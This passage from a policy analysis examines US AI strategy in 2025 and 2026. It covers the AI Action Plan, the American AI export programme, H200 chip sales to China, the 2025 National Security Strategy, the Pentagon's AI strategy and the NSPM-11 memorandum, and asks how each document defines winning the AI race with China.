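The plan does not mention AI that surpasses human ability, under that or any similar name. The closest passage refers to the "vastly expanded capabilities" that future systems could have, which the plan gives as a reason for secure data centres. The plan also acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on how models work and how to control them, because the armed forces cannot rely on a system that nobody can predict. Sullivan made much the same argument in 2024, when he said that safety would help the government to use AI faster.

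Janet Egan of CNAS noted that American companies were concentrating on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. The AI Action Plan aimed to help these companies but did not discuss their main ambition, which may explain why the race it described has no end. If AI could one day do AI research better than people can, the first country to build it might gain a lead that no one could close, which would in a sense end the race. The plan instead described AI as an industrial revolution, which has no definite end.

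When Allen asked about AI and weapons risks, Kratsios said that Biden's officials had been "manically obsessed with existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. He called it one important point in a plan that covers 90 others. The AI Action Plan does not use the term, but it discusses weapons, cyberattacks and unpredictable models, which matter whether or not AI ever threatens humanity as a whole.

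The plan proposes no talks with China or any other rival. The diplomacy in its third pillar is with allies and standards bodies. In 2021 the commission had proposed several subjects for talks with Beijing and Moscow, and in 2024 Biden had at least asked for "guidance on engaging with competitors". The plan also gives no date or condition for the end of the race.

The strongest defence of these gaps is that the plan was never meant to be a strategy, and a list of tasks for the next year or two doesn't need to describe the world of 2040. The signatories wrote that its goals were for "near-term execution". Kratsios said at CSIS that officials had debated whether to write another AI strategy and decided that they wanted actions instead. Allen, who once worked on strategy at the Pentagon, approved because he thought most government strategies were lists of nice things that officials wished would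 happen. But the signatories also claimed that their list would achieve "the President's vision of global AI dominance". Trump's two January orders don't describe that vision either, beyond using the word "dominance".

| Question | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | The Action Plan, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Absent: dominance, with no measure | Implied: the world uses American AI. Absent for how much use is enough |
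| What is the lead for? | Stated, broadly: flourishing, competitiveness and security | Stated: a golden age for Americans, military preeminence and a lasting alliance |
| What place do others get? | Absent | Stated: allies buy American technology and copy American controls; adversaries go without. Absent for China after the race |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent |

### Supporters and critics

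The day after the release, the White House published a collection of praise titled *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. The collection is better evidence of who supported the plan than of its quality, since the White House chose the statements and many came from companies that expected to benefit. Contributors included Meta, Chevron, and a mining association that welcomed what the plan meant for coal. The head of one industry group called it "our moonshot moment". The investor Ravi Mhatre wrote that in AI "you either own the frontier or get commoditized", which implies a race with no end. If he is right, a company that stops leading loses its profits, though a country could lose the frontier and still use AI well. The AI company Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to testing but also asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls.

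The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* gives a fuller argument for racing. It describes the contest as one over "whose policies and values will shape global norms" and warns that if America loses, China's use of technology to control people could spread around the world. This gives the United States a reason beyond profit to seek the lead. One counterargument is that preventing this spread does not require dominance, because if enough governments wrote limits on surveillance into their own laws, those limits could survive even if China later caught up. R Street might answer that governments are more likely to accept such limits from the country that supplies their technology.

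Critics doubted that other countries would accept the arrangement. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between calling for dominance in public and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about their dependence on American cloud companies. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Cameron Kerry agreed that American products had advantages over Chinese ones, but thought an "all-or-nothing sales pitch" would strengthen the demand for sovereign AI. Gertz added that Trump's trade policy had already led partners to ask whether they could trust the United States.

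Egan saw the complete packages as a solution to the same problem, because a country that could buy everything it needed from America would have less reason to build its own systems at great cost. Kratsios drew a similar lesson from his first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. He said they refused because the West had no convenient package to replace it. Critics and supporters agree that complete packages would make buyers more dependent, but critics expect governments to resist this, while supporters expect them to accept it for the convenience. Governments' responses will probably vary, since a large economy can afford alternatives that a small one cannot.

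Several Brookings scholars thought the administration was damaging the research its plan depended on. Raj Korpan said the plan gave the National Science Foundation a long list of tasks while the government had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants. The plan's signatories expected that new scientific breakthroughs might transform AI and called it "imperative" that America make them. Private investment does not fully answer the scholars' objection, because companies have less reason to pay for research that may take twenty years to produce a profit. Supporters could argue that companies pay for most AI development. Allen mentioned that a few technology companies planned to invest $320 billion, compared with roughly $20 billion to $25 billion a year for NASA, but the companies' money builds data centres.

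Other critics asked whether the government could manage the consequences. Landry Signé of Brookings found too little in the plan on accountability and privacy. Kratsios answered that each industry's regulators should handle AI in that industry, so that the people who approve medical devices would also approve AI diagnosis. This works for products with an obvious regulator, but it is less clear who would be responsible for a general-purpose model. Stephanie Pell, also of Brookings, wondered whether agencies that had just lost many employees could recruit the experts the plan called for.

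Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, accepted the claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the standards. He objected that the plan had no policy on competition between American companies, and he expected the biggest ones to use their freedom to hold back newcomers. The plan included some help for smaller firms, such as open models and easier access to computing power. Wheeler's concern also applies to the end-state, because if a handful of companies supplied most of the world's AI, they would in practice hold the dominance that the plan sought for the United States.

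### What officials had done by late 2026

McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) calls the plan's goals nonbinding, but the three orders Trump signed on the day of its release bound federal agencies. Kratsios told the Senate that the orders reflected the plan's three pillars. One dealt with ideological bias in the AI the government buys. Another, on permits for data centres, also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The third set up the export programme.

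| Recommendation | Action by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Export complete packages of American AI | Trump ordered a programme in July 2025; by September Commerce was preparing a request for ideas from industry |
| Speed up permits for data centres | Trump signed an order in July 2025 |
| Buy only AI that is free of ideological bias | Trump signed an order in July 2025 |
| Test Chinese models for propaganda and security flaws | CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in autumn 2025 |
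| Use AI and better data in science | Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 |
| Discourage burdensome state AI laws | Trump signed an order on a national framework in December 2025 |
| Adopt AI faster in the armed forces | The Department of War issued an AI strategy in January 2026 |
| Deny adversaries computing power | Mixed: Commerce eased its policy on selling some chips to China in January 2026, then restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in November |

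The table shows where officials acted but not whether the actions worked. For example, an order to speed up permits does not prove that builders now get them faster. Kratsios's own measure, the time from application to construction, would show whether they do.

The recommendation on computing power matters most for the relationship with China. The government tightened controls in November with a rule addressing the danger Kratsios had described at CSIS, that Chinese companies would train models on chips in other countries. It loosened controls in January, which fits his remark about not cutting everything off better than it fits the plan's text.

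It is difficult to count how many of the other recommendations officials have carried out, partly because the wording is vague. Agencies were to "explore" a nationwide water permit for data centres and to "consider" turning a programme for detecting fake evidence into a formal guideline. An official could claim to have done either after giving it only brief thought. The Action Plan also has no deadlines by which to judge agencies' progress, whereas Biden's 2024 memorandum had about thirty.

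## Exporting American AI: market share as the measure of winning

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). He wrote that the country had to build the best models and also get American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide, which would strengthen alliances and "secure our continued technological dominance". The order made it government policy to promote this adoption and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. By this standard, a health ministry that picks an American system over a Chinese one moves the United States closer to winning, even if the two countries' best models are equally good.

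### How a package gets approved

Trump left it to consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, which cover everything from chips to finished applications. The secretary of commerce must consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of the White House science office before deciding which packages the government will promote. Trump told agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. IAPS's guide *Promoting the Stack* notes that the Action Plan had already named the agencies for this job, including the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods.

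The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme, but companies could not apply until 1 April 2026, more than eight months later. The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package needed five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
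3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Much of the notice concerns what counts as American. The company leading a consortium had to be American, and at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value normally had to come from manufacturing in the United States. That requirement is demanding, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of Nvidia's chips, but officials could make exceptions. Americans had to own and control at least 51 per cent of any company whose model went into a package. An American firm could also adapt and support an open model built by someone else, as long as the developer wasn't from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

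The notice accommodated governments that want their own AI. In "exceptional cases" a foreign company, which officials called a National Champion Enterprise, could supply most of the hardware, or the models, in a package for its home country. This might win over buyers who fear dependence on America, but it also makes success harder to measure. A package built around a local model would count as an American export, even though the buyer's own country supplied the part it probably cared about most.

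Commerce did not plan to rank the proposals or limit how many it approved. Any proposal that officials judged to be in the national interest would qualify.

### What had been sold by late 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November Commerce approved the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead them, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The software company Salesforce leads another. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's package as AI agents that run on its own cloud system and use a mixture of its own and other firms' models. American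 commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu".

Approval can bring introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal finance, but Commerce had warned applicants that it did not guarantee a licence, a loan or a buyer. Apparently no contracts under the programme were publicly known by the start of December 2026, two weeks after the approvals.

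Commerce had by then opened a second route, which lets companies pursuing a particular deal supply only the layers the customer wants. Trump's order required every proposal to include a complete package, so officials have already moved some way towards what buyers ask for.

Commerce also makes deals directly with governments. In November it announced a partnership with Qatar to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Actual sales may fall short of the amount allowed.

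In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is a serious objection if market share is the goal, because such deals raise the American share but are no evidence that the programme works. Microsoft and IBM, for example, had foreign customers long before 2026. Commerce had partly anticipated the problem. It told applicants that their case would be stronger in markets where American help could "materially influence decisions" between American technology and a rival's, but it did not require this.

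Commerce released the remote-access rule, with its licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, on the same Monday that it approved the 33 consortia. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. American companies are largely exempt from the licence requirement, so a business in Jakarta may find it easier to rent computing power from an American operator than to own the chips. This would increase the share of the world's computing that American companies run, though the restrictions seem at odds with attracting foreign customers.

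### Which share, and how much of it

Officials described the goal in terms of scale without giving a figure. In the Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". CyberScoop reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted American systems "deployed at scale around the world". David Sacks, one of the Action Plan's signatories, came closest to defining victory when he argued in 2025 that market share was the test, and that the United States would have won if most of the world ran on American technology.

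Sacks's test is easier to check than "dominance" because "most" means more than half, but the result depends on whether one counts chips or models. A data centre in Malaysia that runs an open Chinese model on Nvidia chips adds to America's share of chips and China's share of models. Nvidia earns the same whichever country's model runs on its chips. Commerce's ban on Chinese open models suggests that officials want America to lead in both chips and models.

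They would also have to decide whether "the world" includes China. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so most of the world could run on American technology without any sales there. The United States may already have met the test on that reading. Sacks's definition therefore doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China, the question on which the administration changed its mind most often.

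### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits that BIS set for China in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there, which amounted to a ban. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. Lutnick defended the reversal in a television interview that month, arguing that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology while holding back its best chips. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Few sales followed, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

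In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump offered approved Chinese customers a much stronger chip, the H200. Its total processing performance is about 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 at which BIS had begun to require licences in October 2022. BIS put the offer into a rule published on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, and now it would consider them case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions:

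- The exports could not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Eligible chips faced a 25 per cent tariff on entering the United States on their way to China.

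The American Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips pass through the United States, where they can be taxed as imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the three months to 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price of every chip, the government collected about $600 million.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", but he did not say how to measure that.

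By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump never granted Nvidia's request to sell China Blackwell, the generation in between. But in November he told Fox News that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, when those chips were no longer the most advanced, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported. Under this sliding scale, Washington can lift the control on any chip once it is old enough, but the lead has no end point because there is always a newer chip to withhold.

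| Question | Executive Order 14320 and the export programme | The January 2026 rule on chips for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Implied: the world uses American AI. Absent for how much use is enough | Absent |
| What is the lead for? | Stated: closer alliances, continued dominance and less dependence on adversaries | Stated, broadly, by Kessler: a stronger American technology ecosystem |
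| What place do others get? | Stated: allies and partners are customers; adversaries are competitors to displace | Stated: China may buy older chips, within limits |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent |

### The chips in Hong Kong

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China restricted imports of the chip because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more and more computing power, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, while roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

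The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were twelve times the 50,000 comparable chips that Biden's diffusion rule would have allowed a country like Poland over three years, before any increase for security assurances. Shared equally among the ten approved companies, they would have given each one 60,000. At a third of top speed, 60,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's danger threshold, in about eight weeks, while 10,000 would need almost a year.

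On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the company's top job the week before, and the remote-access rule had come out the previous day. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped.

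The two American rules of 2026 are hard to reconcile. Under the January rule, BIS would consider licensing the sale of 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company, but under the November rule the same company could not rent even 1,000 of them abroad unless the data centre had a licence. The most likely explanation is a disagreement between departments. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained the week before about Commerce's delays in restricting some Nvidia exports to China, and his department helped to write the November rule. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions as he was about to fly to a summit in Shenzhen, he replied that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

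### Denying chips or creating reliance

The policy changes reflect two theories of what a lead in AI is. In one, the lead is a gap in capability, which the United States protects by denying China computing power. In the other, it is other countries' reliance on American products, which grows with every sale. A Chinese developer's purchase of 10,000 H200s is a loss under the first theory because the developer can train larger models, but supporters of sales would count it as a gain because a Chinese chip maker has lost the order.

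The case for denial is strongest while chips are scarce. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so any chips they receive add directly to what they can build. Nvidia doesn't seem to need them as customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut the company's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, but Kress said the backlog of orders was so large that total revenue would not suffer. If she is right, the common argument that exports to China pay for American research is weak at present, though it would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

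Huang made the best-known case for selling to China. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He worried that keeping American companies out would leave the market to their Chinese competitors. Software is a large part of this concern, because developers write programs for the chips they have, and much of the world's AI software works best on Nvidia's. If Chinese engineers spent ten years working with Huawei's tools instead, they might produce a rival system that Chinese companies could sell to the countries the export programme targets.

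Supporters of denial have only a partial answer to this. They can say that the American lead will have served its purpose by the time China has a good alternative. That reply works only if the purpose is time-limited, such as reaching some decisive capability first or getting through a dangerous period, and no official document names such a purpose.

China's response is the best evidence so far, and it counts more against selling to China than against denial. Selling chips creates reliance only if China is willing to buy them, and Beijing turned away chips that its own companies wanted, even though this hurt them, because it saw reliance as a danger. A supporter of sales could argue that Washington caused this wariness by banning the H20 after first permitting it. That is probably partly true, although China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the 2022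 controls. Whatever its cause, the wariness is hard to reverse, and Lutnick weakened his plan to keep Chinese developers dependent by describing it on television.

The market-share and denial theories of winning are mostly compatible in friendly countries. Trump's order aimed to sell to these countries and displace Chinese suppliers there, which a supporter of denial could readily endorse. The theories conflict where a friendly country's data centres also have Chinese customers. The November rule pushes the operators to choose between those customers and easy access to American chips, so the United States gives up some sales abroad to keep computing power from China.

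A lead based on customers' reliance is hard to use, because carrying out a threat to cut off one customer's supply shows all the others why they need a second supplier. Washington would probably do better with smaller demands, such as the security standards that the export programme already attaches to its packages. This kind of lead ends only when it is lost, since companies have to win their customers again with each new generation of chips. A president couldn't trade it away in a negotiation, because the customers belong to the companies.

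The government sets export controls and BIS can relax them quickly, so they are a natural thing to offer a rival in return for limits on its AI. Without such a deal, the controls would lose their effect once Chinese factories could make chips as good as the ones Washington withholds. Withholding chips can therefore end in a bargain or in Chinese success, whereas reliance on American AI offers no similar bargain.

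How much Washington could gain by trading away the controls depends on what China wants. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that China would concede little for older hardware. Beijing's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November rule, which indicates that China cares more about other kinds of access. China could also withhold gallium, germanium and antimony. Its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire that month, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted. Chinese companies may have valued rented access to the newest chips abroad above ownership of H200s at home. If so, the November rule gave Washington a stronger bargaining position than the January sales did. Trump doesn't appear to have used the rule to bargain. He tied his suggestion about Blackwell to the age of the chips and asked for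 nothing from China in return.

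## The 2025 National Security Strategy and the 2026 military AI directives

Trump's trade officials could measure the American lead in AI by the number of customers for American technology. His national security officials wanted that lead in order to deter and win wars, and they set out their aims in four documents over about six months.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November, but the administration released it on 4 December, according to Lawfare. In January 2026 the Department of War, Trump's new name for the Department of Defense, released an AI strategy and a National Defense Strategy. In June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security.

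### AI in the National Security Strategy

The 2025 National Security Strategy mentions AI in only five places in its 29 pages. The most prominent is a list of five "core, vital national interests", one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The strategy also lists AI among the fields that will decide the future of military power, and predicts that cheap energy will help the country keep its advantage in AI. The other two passages concern the Middle East, where Gulf governments had backed American AI during Trump's visits in May 2025.

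The 2025 National Security Strategy criticizes American strategies since the Cold War as vague platitudes and "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states". It defines a strategy as a concrete plan that connects ends to means, but then fills most of three pages with sentences that begin "We want". Its AI goal, that American standards drive the world forward, is closer to a wish by that definition, because nobody can tell when it has been met. The closest it comes to a measurable goal is growing the economy from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s.

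The 2025 National Security Strategy gives the American technological lead a more specific purpose than "national security". It describes economic and technological preeminence as, in the long term, the surest way to prevent a large war. In Asia this chiefly means a war over Taiwan, which the White House hoped to deter "ideally by preserving military overmatch", meaning enough superiority to win any likely fight. Deterrence has no end point, however, so if preeminence keeps the peace, giving it up would be dangerous in any year.

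A contributor to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Breaking Down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy* found no coherent strategy in the document and doubted that the country could keep its advantages in science and technology while the administration cut billions from research.

### Domination and dominance

On its first page, the 2025 National Security Strategy accuses American foreign policy elites of convincing themselves that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was good for the country, and calls this goal undesirable and impossible. It later commits the United States to global and regional balances of power, and says the country "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself".

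A few months earlier, the Action Plan had opened with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The National Security Strategy promises military dominance "for future generations" and dominance in energy and finance. The administration either contradicted itself or used two similar words to mean different things.

The 2025 National Security Strategy arguably uses the idea of dominance in different senses. It faults American elites for taking on the world's problems at American expense by defending allies who paid too little, opening markets in ways that hollowed out American industry, and tying the country to international institutions. The United States could give up domination in this sense and still have the best AI. The strategy also refers to "Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production", which describes a leading position in an industry, not control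 over other countries.

The distinction between dominance and domination weakens where Washington uses its technology to control other governments' choices. In the Western Hemisphere, the National Security Strategy calls for the countries that depend most on the United States to sign sole-source contracts with American companies, and for foreign companies that build infrastructure to be pushed out. It offers technology sharing to countries that match American export controls, and the Action Plan had already listed penalties for allies that undercut them. A government that signed a sole-source contract on these terms might not see much difference between dominance and domination. The strategy would probably treat signing as a choice, since it says every country should be able to choose between an "American-led world of sovereign countries and free economies" and a parallel one under the influence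 of distant powers.

The balance-of-power principle in the 2025 National Security Strategy creates a harder problem. According to the strategy, Washington must not let any country grow "so dominant that it could threaten our interests". The word "could" makes this a test of a country's capabilities, regardless of its intentions. Chinese officials who applied the same test to the United States could not accept unchallenged American dominance in a technology that will decide the future of military power, even if they believed Washington had no wish to rule anyone.

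A country can coherently seek technological superiority without seeking to rule others, so the two statements are compatible as a description of American intentions. This reading is more convincing for cloud services than for weapons, and it gives a rival no reason to stop competing.

### A "decent peace" with China

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) on 23 January. The strategy says its goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". It aims to prevent anyone from dominating the United States or its allies, and describes a "decent peace" as possible on "terms favorable to Americans but that China can also accept and live under".

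None of the AI strategies from 2021 to 2025 describes a settled relationship with China in this way. The Cold War paper NSC-68 made the end of American pressure depend on a change in the Soviet government's behavior. Hegseth's officials wrote that their peace "does not require regime change or some other existential struggle", and asked only that potential opponents keep their demands "reasonable and cabined".

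The armed forces would build a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, so that China would expect any attack there to fail. They would also talk more with the Chinese military about strategic stability and keeping incidents from escalating. Both efforts would help Trump negotiate from a position of strength.

Under a strategy of denial, planners could in principle say how large a lead the country needs, because a defender only has to make an invasion fail. The 2021 commission's target, a lead of two chip generations, was similarly definite. But the Pentagon's officials also wanted a "favorable" balance of military power, forces "second to none" and the ability to strike devastatingly anywhere in the world, aims with no obvious upper limit. They expected the peace to last "for decades to come", and since it would rest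 on American strength, the lead would have to last as long.

Readers disagreed about how much the softer language meant. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) stressed the change of tone. The Human Security Centre's *2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* doubted that it was a meaningful shift, partly because of reports about an earlier draft. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* found some continuity with earlier strategies and called the document, in effect, a second policy statement with no plan for carrying it out. One reason to take the language seriously is that officials kept using it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the aim was to "prevent China from becoming the hegemon of the Indo-Pacific", according to Medill on the Hill's *New defense strategy prioritizes China as lawmakers question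 Middle East operations* (2026).

The public text of the 2026 National Defense Strategy mentions AI once, as one of the technologies that weapons factories should adopt. Readers cannot tell from it whether a decent peace is compatible with American dominance in AI or depends on it. But this omission is weak evidence of what officials think, because the law requires a classified strategy with an unclassified summary and only the summary is public, as KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* points out.

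### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Hegseth signed a separate six-page AI strategy on 9 January, two weeks before the defence strategy. It was one of that day's three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and he followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

The Department of War (2026) quoted the policy of sustaining American AI dominance from Trump's January 2025 order and applied it to the armed forces as "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and started seven projects, each with one responsible leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. The projects include a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, software agents that help commanders plan and carry out attacks, and access to leading American models for the department's three million staff.

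Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly the projects put AI into use, and said that each effort's continued funding would depend largely on figures for usage and effect. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. An outsider with access to the figures could check whether the 30-day target was met.

Meeting the 30-day target would also address Paul Scharre's 2024 criticism that the Pentagon adopted AI too slowly to benefit from the American lead. If the Pentagon met the target and American laboratories were 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, the low end of his estimate, American forces would have models about 17 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. This applies only to closed models, because Chinese forces can download an open model the day it is released.

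Still, the target measures how fast the Pentagon buys software. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces already led their adversaries in integrating AI, but he did not say by how much. He wanted the department to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", but did not explain how anyone would measure an enemy's adaptation. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and he set no level at which dominance would be secure.

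Hegseth concluded from this that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend. If the race has no end, that ranking of risks is permanent too. A commander who wanted to slow down for safety would have to argue each year for an exception. Hegseth also created a board, meeting monthly, that could waive testing and other requirements not set by statute.

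He said the purpose was to make American forces "more lethal and efficient". The memorandum does not mention peace, China or negotiations. One project, Project Grant, would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The phrase is obscure, but it may mean using AI to keep pressure on an opponent and read its reactions. That would fit badly with the promise of "strength, not confrontation" that Hegseth signed two weeks later. The memorandum's classified annex may explain more.

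### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and others in June. The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has four pillars:

1. Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
2. Adaptation: they start from commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where nothing on the market is suitable.
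3. Assurance: the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch them off.
4. Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for keeping to this.

Trump presented the "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" as the result of these efforts. He defined eleven terms in the memorandum, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but the only word he defined from that promise was "AI". He used "overmatch" twice without defining it. Another defined term, "AI incident response", appears nowhere else in the public text, possibly because officials cut the passage that used it or moved it to the classified annex.

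In military usage, a decisive advantage is one that settles the outcome of a fight. A country could have one over Iran and not over China, so "any and all" requires an advantage over the strongest adversary. It may be impossible to know whether an advantage is decisive before a war. The closest thing to a measure is an order to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff, but agencies could close this gap completely without gaining anything on China. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow purchasing have left the armed forces behind ordinary customers.

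To make the advantage last, Trump told the security agencies to help companies protect their most advanced technology from dangers such as malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. He also told the agencies to help with personnel vetting and data-centre security. These measures are sensible, but they can only slow copying. Chinese laboratories could still make the same discoveries themselves, so a lasting advantage also depends on American companies continuing to make discoveries first.

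The memorandum gives three uses for military AI: protecting American troops, striking precisely enough to spare civilians, and keeping technical overmatch. The first two would be valuable even if a rival had the same technology, but the third is by definition an advantage over rivals.

### Who can limit the advantage

The memorandum's most contested order, in its third pillar, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

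Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Both connect the memorandum to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Nguyen, the company refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Hegseth's January strategy had already extended the Pentagon's position to all its contracts for AI services, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" to them within 180 days.

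The government's argument is understandable, since no army wants a weapon that its manufacturer can turn off during a war. But the order covers the *capability* to disable a system, and a contract can only forbid using that capability. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could still stop it in breach of the contract. To comply fully, an agency would need to run its own copy of the weights on its own machines, which would also make it harder for the developer to withdraw a model quickly after finding that it was dangerous.

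Foreign buyers of American AI have the same worry. A ministry that uses an American AI package depends on a company that Washington can command, and the Action Plan did not promise security of supply. Many governments would like the United States to give them the same guarantee that the White House demanded for American forces. Offering it would make the export programme more attractive but would also give up most of the leverage that foreign reliance creates.

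Nguyen thought the memorandum showed security agencies adjusting to being large customers of a technology they did not design and cannot replicate. This weakens the promise of an enduring advantage, because the lead belongs mostly to a few companies and the government's share of it depends on good relations with them. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The pillar on adaptation partly addresses this problem, since having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace, though a replacement may be weaker.

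Because companies cannot set limits, only the law and the chain of command remain to do so. Nguyen found it unresolved whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into statute. Horowitz thought that making commanders accountable was the right approach, and close to Biden's, but that it works only if the people enforcing it respect other institutions. He saw little trust that this White House would do so. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum creates no oversight body or reporting requirement for its ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance.

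### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in one sentence near the end of section 3. The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
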